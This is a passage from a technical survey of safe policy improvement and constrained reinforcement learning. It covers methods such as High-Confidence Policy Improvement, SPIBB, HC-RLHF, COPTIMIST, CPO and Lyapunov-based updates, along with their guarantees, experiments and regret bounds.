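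The document-ranking experiments were harder. The learner ordered search results and observed simulated clicks on the top ten. In the noisiest setting, users clicked on 40% of the irrelevant documents they looked at and 60% of the most relevant ones. The table shows the total gain over the baseline after ten million queries, where each query has a ranking-quality score between 0 and 1:

| Dataset and clicks | SEA | BSEA | Ordinary online ranker |
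|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K, perfect clicks | 996,332 | 1,125,342 | 1,180,033 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, noisy clicks | 1 | 1 | 849,714 |
| Istella-s, noisy clicks | 0 | 0 | −138,289 |

On Istella-s, where almost 90% of documents are irrelevant, SEA kept the baseline and avoided a large loss. It also kept the baseline on MSLR-WEB10K when clicks were noisy, but there it missed a large gain. BSEA's results were the same, so the confidence margins did not cause the missed gain. The learner never found a policy that looked better on the log, which fits earlier findings that learning from very noisy logged data is difficult.

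BSEA never performed meaningfully worse than the baseline in these experiments and often gained more than SEA, so the results don't show a practical benefit from the confidence bounds. Deploying the new policy can help, however. With perfect clicks on MSLR-WEB10K, SEA's final ranker scored 0.43, while a method that learned only from the baseline's data reached 0.35.

### High-Confidence Policy Improvement

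In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh deal with MDPs and keep the training and test data separate. The user sets a floor, such as the baseline's estimated value, and a failure probability δ. The method then works as follows:

1. It puts a fifth of the logged trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. It uses the training set to search for one candidate policy.
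3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from the test set.
4. If the bound meets the floor, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

Testing only one candidate matters because each extra test is another chance to approve a policy below the floor. If 20 candidates are all slightly below the floor and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

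In step 2, the method uses the training set to predict a policy's lower bound on the test set. It searches for the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass. With few trajectories, this search tends to find policies that score well on the training data but fail on the test set. To prevent this, the method can restrict the search to mixtures of the baseline and a new policy, and use cross-validation to choose how far a mixture may move from the baseline. Staying close to the baseline also keeps the importance weights moderate.

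Thomas and colleagues offer three lower bounds for step 3. The first replaces every weighted return above a cap with the cap. This can only reduce the average, so the bound remains valid, and it limits the influence of rare, very large weights. The second is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed. The third is a bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the data 2,000 times. In a check on simulated data with a heavy upper tail, the first bound was never too high in 100,000 trials at any sample size, although the target error rate was 5%. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%. The first bound is therefore safe but needs more data than the other two, whose guarantees are only approximate.

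The difference was large in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. The first bound never allowed a change of policy with 50 trajectories. It allowed improvement with 900, or with 400 when the search used mixtures, while the bootstrap allowed it with as few as 50. All three methods found an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories.

Thomas and colleagues also ran the method repeatedly, so that each approved policy collected data for the next one. They tested this version on a small grid, on Mountain Car and on a simulation of targeted advertising built from a large company's data. No approved policy was below the floor on the grid or in advertising, and less than 0.6% were in Mountain Car, well under the allowed 5%.

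The guarantee weakens with repeated use. The paper claims that over k rounds of testing, the probability of ever approving a policy below the floor is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% at 20 rounds. The experiments also reused old test data to choose later candidates, which partly reintroduces the problem the split was meant to solve. The researchers argue that this effect is small compared with how conservative the first bound is.

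### SPIBB: copying the baseline where data are scarce

High-Confidence Policy Improvement accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead decides for each state-action pair whether the new policy may differ from the baseline. SPIBB estimates a model of the MDP from the log and counts how often each pair occurs. If a pair occurs fewer than N times, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. SPIBB gives all the remaining probability in each state to the best of the well-sampled actions.

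Suppose the factory from the earlier example has 100 records of a machine in its normal state, and N is 10:

| Speed | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Ordinary learning | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 5.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 30 | 5.4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| High | 6 | 6.5 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Low | 4 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

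The last four columns show the probability of choosing each speed. Ordinary learning always picks high speed because of six records in which the machine may have avoided overheating by luck. SPIBB moves probability only from normal to medium speed. The looser variant can also reduce the probability of a rarely tried action, but not increase it, so it stops choosing low speed. Laroche and colleagues prove a guarantee only for the strict version.

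The guarantee uses discounted rewards, where a reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at least the baseline's value minus

(4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2SA · 2ˢ/δ)) − (estimated improvement)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible total reward, and the estimated improvement is the difference between the two policies' values in the estimated model. The logarithm stands outside the square root in the original paper, but a later paper by Laroche and others gives the correct form.

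Earlier results of this kind required every state-action pair to occur often enough in the log. SPIBB needs no such condition because the user picks N. A very high N makes the new policy a copy of the baseline, and N = 0 removes the protection. In between, a higher N gives a better guarantee but leaves less room for improvement.

The guarantee is vacuous at realistic values of N. For a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 181 when N is 10, although no policy can lose more than 1. N would have to be about 33 million to reduce the term to 0.1. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats SPIBB as a practical alternative to methods that need substantial data for each state-action pair. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at low thresholds comes from experiments.

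### The SPIBB benchmarks

Laroche and colleagues used a grid of this size, where the agent moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time. The baseline's value was 0.4 and the best possible value was 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets of various sizes, trained a policy on each, and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1%.

Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average, but its worst policies were disastrous, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they occurred only once or twice in the log, so one lucky outcome could make them look excellent. The looser variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The strict version fell slightly below the baseline only with a low N and ten trajectories.

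High-Confidence Policy Improvement was also nearly safe, but it ended further from the optimum. The researchers used its best-performing setting, δ = 0.9, which means accepting a 90% chance of failure, so the method's usual settings must have been very restrictive here.

In a second test, on random MDPs with 50 states, the best method depended on how good the baseline was. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning had the best average performance and was also the safest, while SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a baseline close to optimal, only the two versions of SPIBB were safe in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB is therefore most useful to a company whose current policy is already good.

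Laroche and colleagues cite a result that methods based on importance weighting need exponentially more data as episodes get longer. SPIBB's error term grows only linearly with episode length, if V_max stays fixed. But SPIBB has to count visits to states, which is impossible if the states are continuous and never repeat exactly. For a simulated helicopter, the researchers replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the log contained, and trained a neural network. Ordinary deep learning did worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB did better than the baseline on average with a threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of 8 or more.

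### When the baseline's probabilities are unknown

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities to copy them. If doctors or machine operators made the decisions, a company may have only a record of their actions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate the probabilities from the log. If operators chose medium speed in 30 of 100 records, the estimate is 0.3.

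This adds a second term to the possible loss:

(2R_max/(1 − γ)) · √((3SA + 4 log(1/δ′))/(2n))

where R_max is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of logged trajectories, and δ′ is an additional failure probability, which counts twice. Raising the threshold N doesn't reduce this term. Nor do longer trajectories, because all the steps in a trajectory depend on how it began. For the 25-state grid, it takes about 25 million trajectories to bring the term down to 0.1 with δ′ = 0.05. The proof also relies on an informal argument that two of the estimation errors partly cancel out.

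The experiments are more encouraging. On random MDPs with a baseline close to optimal, SPIBB did slightly better on average with estimated probabilities than with the true ones. The worst results were poorer with small datasets but similar from about 100 trajectories onwards. On the helicopter problem, where the baseline's average reward was 2.27, Simão and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 datasets of each size:

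| Method | Beat the baseline, 3,000 steps | Average reward | Beat the baseline, 10,000 steps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Ordinary deep learning | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) introduces Soft-SPIBB, which limits the total change from the baseline policy in each state instead of using a threshold. A change to an action's probability counts more toward this limit if the log contains little evidence about that action.

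The thresholds for SPIBB in this table were 1 for the small datasets and 3 for the large ones. For the versions with an estimated baseline, the researchers chose the thresholds by trying several values and testing the resulting policies in a simulator. A hospital with only a log would have to try the policies on patients to compare thresholds this way.

### Actions that the baseline never takes

Neither importance weighting nor SPIBB can make up for evidence missing from the log. If Zonlex has only ever shown page A, importance weighting gives a policy that always shows page B an estimated value of zero, because no logged visit matches its choices. Thomas and colleagues note that importance weighting underestimates a policy's value in such cases, which makes the test more likely to keep the baseline. SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for page B, which is zero. Both methods therefore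 keep the baseline even if page B is far better, and a longer log of page A wouldn't change that.

Actions that the baseline rarely takes cause a milder form of the same problem. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) assume that every kind of patient has a probability of at least κ of receiving each of two treatments. Their main regret bound grows with 1/κ², so if κ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the learner needs about 100 times as many records for the same bound. They also assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how strong they looked, the drug will seem better than it is.

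Their method can abstain for some patients. It uses half the data to find the policies that look nearly optimal, and the other half to choose a policy that abstains where it disagrees with the apparent best one. If abstaining means keeping the current treatment, a clinic can change the treatment only of patients for whom the evidence is clear.

A company can also solve the problem by making its baseline more random. Zonlex, for instance, could show an untried page to one visitor in ten, as it could under EpsMix, and still meet its floor on average. The gridworld and helicopter baselines in the SPIBB experiments already chose actions at random, so those results don't show how much SPIBB could improve a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state.

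### A held-out test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the split between training and test data to language models. As is usual in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to predict their judgements. They use two such models, a reward model that scores how helpful an answer is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. They aim to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

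The method, HC-RLHF, first trains a candidate model on one set of prompts, using a stricter cost limit than necessary so that the candidate is more likely to pass a later safety test. The candidate then answers a separate set of prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, the method returns no model, and the developer can keep the original one.

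The candidate can answer the test prompts without any user seeing the answers, so the method doesn't need importance weights, which would be extremely variable for answers made up of hundreds of word choices. But the guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, not to actual harm, so a harmful answer that the cost model scores as harmless also counts as harmless in the test. Chittepu and colleagues also point out that the guarantee assumes users' prompts stay similar to the test prompts, which may not hold if people rephrase their requests to get around the safeguards.

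In the main experiment on the guarantee, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and evaluation on a large separate dataset confirmed that they all met the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent successes would happen about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee well. The experiment shows that the training produced safe candidates, but since none were unsafe, it doesn't show whether the safety test would catch one that was.

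A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the extra margin or the final test. It used a model with three billion parameters and five cost limits, from 0 down to −12, and 4,000 prompts were held back for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. There was only one run for each limit, so chance may explain some of the difference. The published algorithm also compares the upper bound with zero regardless of the limit, which is correct only when the limit is zero.

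The extra caution did not make the answers less useful by the paper's measures. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that writes N answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The method chooses an N above 1 only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement over a single answer. It compares several values of N on the same data, so it uses bounds that hold for all of them at once. The guarantee is asymptotic, so with a small dataset it holds only approximately.

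## Continuous control with neural networks

CUCRL2 and the other tabular methods count visits to states and actions, which is impossible for a walking robot with continuous joint angles and motor torques. The robot's policy is usually a neural network with thousands of parameters. The conservative constraint still makes sense for such a robot, but most research on continuous control limits a separate cost, such as the time spent in a danger zone, and sets no minimum on reward.

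### COPTIMIST: judging new policies by old episodes

*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) keeps the conservative constraint but does not use a model of the environment. Its algorithm, COPTIMIST, treats each policy as an arm of a bandit. Unlike pulling an ordinary arm, running one policy for an episode also gives evidence about any other policy that might have behaved the same way.

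COPTIMIST extracts this evidence by importance weighting. Weights multiplied over hundreds of random actions would be far too variable, so in their experiments with COPTIMIST, Daoudi and colleagues randomise the controller's parameters instead. The learner draws the parameters θ from a normal distribution before the episode and keeps them until the end. A policy is now a distribution over parameters, and the weight of a past episode depends only on its θ, however long the episode was:

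w(θ) = (t − 1) · p_new(θ) / [n₁p₁(θ) + n₂p₂(θ) + …]

Here p_new is the density of the policy being evaluated, and nᵢ is the number of past episodes, out of t − 1, in which the learner used the distribution pᵢ.

Suppose a controller has one parameter, θ, drawn for each episode from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The learner has run 60 episodes with a mean of 0 and 40 with a mean of 1, and wants to use them to evaluate a mean of 0.5. An episode with θ = 0.5 gets a weight of 1.13, and one with θ = −1 gets 0.78. These weights are close to 1, so the old episodes are nearly as useful as new ones, but they would be almost useless for evaluating a mean of 6.

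In each episode, COPTIMIST does the following:

1. It estimates the value of each policy as the weighted average of past returns, after reducing very large weights to a cap.
2. It computes a margin for each estimate, which is wider for policies that differ more from those already played.
3. It proposes the policy with the highest estimate plus margin.
4. It adds up the estimates minus margins for all policies played so far and the proposed one. If the total is at least (1 − α)tμ₀, it plays the proposed policy. Otherwise it falls back on the baseline.

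If the weights have a finite average square v, the margin is about

2.75 · G · √(v · log(1/δₜ)/(t − 1))

where G is the highest possible return and δₜ is the share of δ assigned to episode t. With 100 policies and δ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 episodes is still 41% of G, even if v has its lowest possible value of 1.

### What the theorem covers

With probability at least 1 − δ, COPTIMIST satisfies the constraint in every episode. If v is finite, its regret over T episodes is, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the problem, of order

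√T + Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀))

The first term is the regret of OPTIMIST, the same algorithm without a safety test. The second term has the same denominator as the bounds for CLUCB and CUCB-VI, and the proof again starts from the last time the algorithm fell back to the baseline.

The theorem assumes that v stays finite for every policy in the set, whatever the learner has played before, but a finite v can still be large enough to make the bound meaningless. In Daoudi and colleagues' own grid experiment, the means range from −5 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If all the data came from one end of this range, v for a policy at the other end would be e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

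As in the CUCRL2 experiments, the learner also re-evaluates past policies with its current data, which the proof doesn't cover. As with EpsMix, the floor holds only on average over a random draw, here of the controller's parameters.

### A grid and a car on a hill

The first test used a small grid like the one in the CUCB-VI experiment, with a goal worth 0.5 and a trap worth −1. With α = 0.1, neither COPTIMIST nor CUCB-VI violated the constraint, and CUCB-VI had lower regret. The grid was easy for COPTIMIST because every policy in its set followed a known optimal policy with some probability and otherwise acted at random, so it only had to learn how often to follow the optimal policy.

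The second test was a continuous version of Mountain Car, with 300 steps per episode and two parameters to learn. The baseline was a half-trained policy from OPTIMIST with a value of 17, and α was 0.5, so the floor was only 8.5. OPTIMIST learned faster but violated the constraint for a while. COPTIMIST never violated it and ended with almost the same return.

To get this result, Daoudi and colleagues limited the margin to 20. They had first tried a limit of 100, but the learner needed more than 5,000 episodes because the calculated margins were still around 100 at that point. With a margin of 100, a policy with an estimated value of 90 counts as −10, and the learner needs more than two baseline episodes to offset playing it once. A limit of 20 solves this but removes the guarantee. The run without violations is therefore evidence that the theoretical margins are too wide, but it does not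 test the theorem.

### Replacing the guarantee with an ensemble

COPTIMIST doesn't scale to neural networks. Searching for the most promising policy takes too much computation, the margin may be impossible to compute, and two networks may behave so differently that data from one are of little use in evaluating the other. Daoudi and colleagues therefore keep the structure of the algorithm and replace its parts. Any standard method can propose the next policy. Fitted Q-evaluation then estimates the policy's value by training a network to predict the future reward of each action under that policy, working backwards from the end of the episode.

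They measure the uncertainty in two ways. One is a bootstrap, whose confidence interval is valid only as the amount of data goes to infinity. The other is to train several networks on random subsets of the data and subtract λ standard deviations from their average, which gives no confidence guarantee.

Suppose five networks estimate a policy's value at 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104. Their standard deviation is 2.8, so the pessimistic estimate is 97.2 for λ = 1 and 85.9 for λ = 5. The spread measures only how much the networks disagree, so if they all make the same mistake and the true value is 70, both estimates are too high. Value networks are known to overestimate, so Daoudi and colleagues also raise the floor by replacing α with a smaller number. Halving α = 0.2, for example, would raise the floor from 80% to 90% of the baseline's value. They found this adjustment necessary for a fully conservative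 learner in the larger problems.

The neural version has neither a regret bound nor a known probability of violating the constraint. Its evidence comes from three simulated tasks, each with a half-trained baseline and averages over three runs:

| Task | Learning method | Uncertainty estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | DQN | Bootstrap | Stayed close to the baseline early on and reached the maximum return |
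| Cheetah (running) | SAC | Five networks, λ = 5 | Safe most of the time |
| Hopper (hopping on one leg) | SAC | Five networks, λ = 1 | Safe most of the time |

In CartPole, ordinary DQN fell far below the constraint at first, and the conservative version avoided this with little loss of return. Daoudi and colleagues show returns and violations only as curves, so they give no figure for "most of the time". They also chose the lower λ for Hopper because the learner needed to explore more there, which means they adjusted how cautious the safety test was to make learning work. A user with a real robot could do this only by risking the robot.

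The baseline sometimes helped the learner as well as restraining it, because its episodes contained useful data that could make the conservative learner converge faster. Daoudi and colleagues say this effect needs more study.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Methods that limit a separate cost are older and far more widely used. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from a policy whose expected cost is below a limit τ and improve it in small steps. Their algorithm, CPO, relies on the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s instead of following its current policy. A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. From the current policy πₖ, CPO looks for the new policy π that maximises the average of A(s, a), subject to

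C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ τ

average KL divergence between π and πₖ ≤ ω

where C(πₖ) is the current policy's expected discounted cost and γ is the discount factor. The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities change. In both averages, the actions come from the new policy but the states come from the current one, so the learner can estimate everything from episodes it has just collected.

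This shortcut is also the first source of error. A robot that turns slightly more towards a danger zone will spend more time near its edge, and the formula ignores that. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

τ + √(2ω) · γ · ε/((1 − γ)²)

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99, ω = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the possible excess is 140. If an unsafe step costs 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy strictly within the limit, by charging for each change in the policy, but its steps are too small to be practical.

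Running CPO on a neural network introduces more errors. CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost, estimates them from a limited number of episodes, and then shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds. If a policy still breaks the limit and the approximate problem has no solution, CPO takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost. Achiam and colleagues therefore call their guarantee "near-constraint satisfaction". It covers only the expected cost of each policy, not the cost of individual episodes.

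The experiments with constrained policy optimization (CPO) used simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout. A Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the penalty as it learns, usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one task, its cost rose sharply when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the penalty increased too slowly. A fixed penalty worked even worse in that task. A coefficient of 1 led to very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5 the robot never earned any reward.

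In most of these tests, CPO constrained a deliberately inflated cost, which included the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. Without this addition, it still came close to meeting the limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) is less favourable, arguing that CPO's guarantee holds only with unlimited samples and that in practice the cost swings around the limit and often exceeds it. One reason is that the constraint has no effect on the update until the policy is close to the limit. The paper's method shapes the region permitted for each update so that it lies entirely inside the safe set.

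### The Lyapunov method

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, split the limit for a whole episode into a separate limit for each state. They begin with a safe baseline whose expected cost C₀ is below τ, and divide the unused amount by the baseline's expected number of steps, N:

e = (τ − C₀)/N

In each state, the new policy may raise the expected future cost by at most e compared with the baseline. If the baseline's expected cost is 3, the limit is 5 and every episode lasts ten steps, e is 0.2. The ten increases add up to at most 2, so the new policy stays within the limit.

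Suppose that in some state the baseline's action leads to a future cost of 1.0, while a faster route leads to 1.8. The new policy can take the faster route with a probability of at most 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The update selects the policy that performs best on the main task within these local limits. That policy becomes the baseline for the next update, which recalculates C₀, N and e.

The name comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function tracks a quantity, such as energy, that a stable system keeps losing. Here the function L(x) is a limit on the total future cost from state x. A policy is safe if the immediate cost in every state x plus the average value of L in the next state is at most L(x), and the value of L in the starting state is at most τ.

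If the environment is known and the calculations are exact, every update of a safe policy produces another safe policy that does at least as well on the task. This is stronger than CPO's guarantee, which allows violations even with exact calculations. But the local limits may exclude the best policy if the baseline differs too much from it, and Chow and colleagues don't guarantee that the updates reach the optimum.

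With neural networks, safety depends on how accurately the learner estimates future costs and episode lengths. The network also learns to copy the calculated action probabilities from only a sample of states, so it can deviate from them in other states. Chow and colleagues tested the neural-network versions on a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles, not on continuous control. They started with a random baseline, which made the task harder. Once the learner had found a safe policy, all later policies were safe, while the Lagrangian method was more likely to violate the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) explains that the 2018 algorithms don't carry over easily to continuous actions because they choose actions through value functions.

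### Staying near a baseline that may be unsafe

A baseline can also serve as a guide instead of a standard. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020) introduces SPACE, which repeats three steps. It changes the policy to increase reward, moves it closer to the baseline, and then projects it onto the policies that satisfy the cost limit, which means choosing a nearby one. The last step is necessary because the baseline may come from someone with different limits. For instance, a demonstration by a fast driver can teach a car how to steer even if the car has to drive more slowly.

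SPACE earned more reward and met the limit sooner than PCPO, a similar method without a baseline. However, its early policies could be unsafe, since it did not meet the limit from the start. SPACE lets the policy move further from the baseline as learning progresses, but does not guarantee that the permitted region grows enough to include the best policy. Unlike in COPTIMIST, staying close to the baseline does not guarantee a minimum reward.

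### Violations in a 2026 benchmark

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven methods for limiting cost, plus the unconstrained method PPO, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each learner trained for 500 million steps, with an average cost of 25 per episode as the limit. The table counts the 24 combinations of task and level in which the final policy was within the limit, averaged over ten runs, and those in which it also earned the most reward of all the safe methods:

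| Method | How it handles cost | Within the limit | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | Adjustable penalty | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Small policy changes, as in CPO | 20 | 6 |
| PPOPID | Adjustable penalty that reacts faster | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
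| PPOSauté | Includes the remaining cost budget in the state | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 3 | 2 |

Some failures exceeded the cost limit only slightly. PPOLag's only failure was a cost of 25.3. Some successful policies met the limit but achieved little. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk without putting certain feet down, PPOLag had a cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.0. A robot that hardly moves satisfies a cost limit, but a conservative constraint would reject it if the baseline could walk.

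Final results don't show whether a method stayed within the cost limit during training. For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average excess over the limit across the whole run, at the easiest level. When a humanoid robot had to run below a speed limit, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all broke the constraint during training, although all three met it at the end. P3O's average excess was larger than the cost limit itself, which was 25. FOCOPS stayed within the limit but barely learned to move. Across the tasks, P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the largest violations on nearly every task where any occurred.

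All four methods had noticeable violations in two tasks, pushing a block past hazards and circling inside a boundary. In two others, none ever exceeded the limit, but even PPO ended up within it there, so the constraint had little to restrict. These figures measure the size of violations, not their frequency. An average excess of 25 could mean a cost of 50 throughout training, or a cost of 125 for a quarter of it and no violations otherwise.

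*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern on another set of simulated tasks, where most algorithms had trouble finding a consistently safe policy because their updates oscillated near the limit. The paper's method, IP3O, had negligible violations on all but one of those tasks but earned slightly less reward.

CRAX doesn't include CPO, the Lyapunov method or any method with a baseline to fall back on. Its learners have to try unsafe behaviour to discover that it is unsafe, and Tomilin and colleagues say this causes the violations in the pushing and circling tasks. A robot that already has a safe controller could avoid some of those mistakes, but the direct evidence for this from COPTIMIST's neural version is limited to three runs on each of three tasks.

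## The cost of the constraint in each setting

The regret bounds for CLUCB, C-SquareCB, CUCB-VI and COPTIMIST share essentially the same denominator, αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀). Yang and colleagues explain this denominator with a reduction that turns a regret bound for unconstrained learning into one for learning under the conservative constraint, both in bandits and in MDPs that restart after each episode. The reduction doesn't cover environments that never restart, so it can't show how much of CUCRL2's larger bound is necessary.

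### How much budget exploration needs

Suppose an unconstrained algorithm has a regret of ξ√t after t episodes, where ξ measures how hard the problem is to learn. A bandit round counts as an episode with one step, and for K arms ξ² is about K. Over t episodes the algorithm earns tμ⋆ − ξ√t, while the floor requires (1 − α)tμ₀. Since μ⋆ = μ₀ + Δ₀, the shortfall is

ξ√t − t · (Δ₀ + αμ₀)

The first term dominates early on. Later the algorithm mostly plays good policies, which earn more than the floor requires, and the second term takes over. The shortfall is largest at t = ξ²/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)²), where it equals

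ξ²/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀))

The learner must have saved this much budget. Each baseline episode adds αμ₀, so the learner needs

n₀ = ξ²/(4αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀))

baseline episodes. Each of them adds Δ₀ to the regret, so the cost of conservatism is Δ₀n₀. The horizon T doesn't appear, because the shortfall peaks at the same point however long the run lasts.

Take ten arms, so that ξ² = 10, with a baseline of 0.5 and a best arm of 0.6. At α = 0.1, the floor is 0.45 per round. The worst point comes after 111 exploratory rounds, in which the learner has averaged 0.30. It is then 16.7 below the floor, and it recovers this by about round 444 of its exploration. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the costs are:

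| α | Largest shortfall | Budget added by each baseline play | Baseline plays | Added regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16.7 | 0.05 | 333 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 20.0 | 0.025 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 23.8 | 0.005 | 4,762 | 476 |

A stricter constraint hardly changes the budget, but the learner needs much longer to accumulate it. Without the constraint, regret is ξ√T, which is 316 over 10,000 rounds and 3,162 over a million. At α = 0.1, the constraint adds about 10% to regret over 10,000 rounds and 1% over a million.

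A larger gap Δ₀ reduces the number of baseline plays, because exploration starts to earn more than the baseline sooner, but each baseline play then adds more regret. If the baseline is already optimal, the learner may need 1,000 baseline plays at α = 0.1, but they add no regret. As the gap grows, the total added regret rises towards a limit of ξ²/(4αμ₀), which is 50 here.

### The lower bound

The same calculation shows that a conservative learner can't manage with much less. Suppose that no unconstrained algorithm can guarantee a regret below ξ√t. If we remove the baseline episodes from a conservative learner's run, what remains is the run of an unconstrained algorithm. On some problem, that run falls short of the floor by at least ξ²/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)), and only baseline play can cover the shortfall. The regret is therefore at least of the order of the larger of

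ξ√T and ξ²Δ₀/(αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀))

provided the run is long enough, which means about 1,444 rounds in the example at α = 0.1. Researchers no longer have to construct hard problems for each setting with the constraint built in, as Wu and colleagues did in 2016. Their lower bound of K/(αμ₀) corresponds to the case in which the gap makes up more than 90% of Δ₀ + αμ₀.

The argument assumes that playing the baseline gives the learner no useful information. In Yang and colleagues' formal model of an MDP, a baseline episode gives a fixed reward and ends immediately. In their linear bandit, the baseline's reward does not depend on the unknown weights. A baseline that sometimes acts at random, like the maintenance rule in the tests of CUCRL2, gives the learner data about other actions, so the learner might need fewer baseline episodes than the lower bound implies.

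The constants also leave a wide range for the number of baseline plays. The unconstrained lower bound that Yang and colleagues use for bandits contains a factor of 1/27, and their upper bound for UCB contains a factor of 8√(log T). For the example at α = 0.1 over 10,000 rounds, the lower-bound factor gives less than one baseline play and the upper-bound factor gives about 196,000. The formula is a better guide to how the cost changes with α, μ₀ and Δ₀ than to how large it is.

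### Saving the whole budget first

BudgetFirst saves enough budget to cover UCB's regret for the entire run. In the example, this takes 6,325 of 10,000 rounds, or 63,246 of a million. But the learner never needs that much at once, because by the time UCB's regret is that high, the learner has also played many good arms and the tolerated loss has kept growing.

Budget-Exploration, by Yang and colleagues, keeps the two stages and saves only enough to cover the largest shortfall. It plays the baseline 333 times in either run and then explores without further checks. Its regret has the same order as the lower bound whenever the unconstrained algorithm's regret does. A learner can therefore achieve the best possible order without alternating between exploring and saving the way Conservative UCB does.

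Budget-Exploration requires the value of Δ₀, which a company looking for a better page can't know in advance. Setting Δ₀ to zero in the formula for n₀ is always safe, but it raises the number of baseline plays from 333 to 1,000. A more serious practical problem is that the learner needs a regret bound with explicit constants that holds at every point in time. With the published constant for UCB, the first stage would last longer than the whole run.

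Their second algorithm, LCBCE, avoids both requirements by checking a lower confidence bound on the budget before each exploratory episode. It works with any unconstrained algorithm that can provide lower bounds on the values of the policies it plays. The paper's text gives the correct condition for exploring, but its pseudocode gives a wrong one, under which each fallback to the baseline would make exploration harder to approve and the learner would never leave the baseline.

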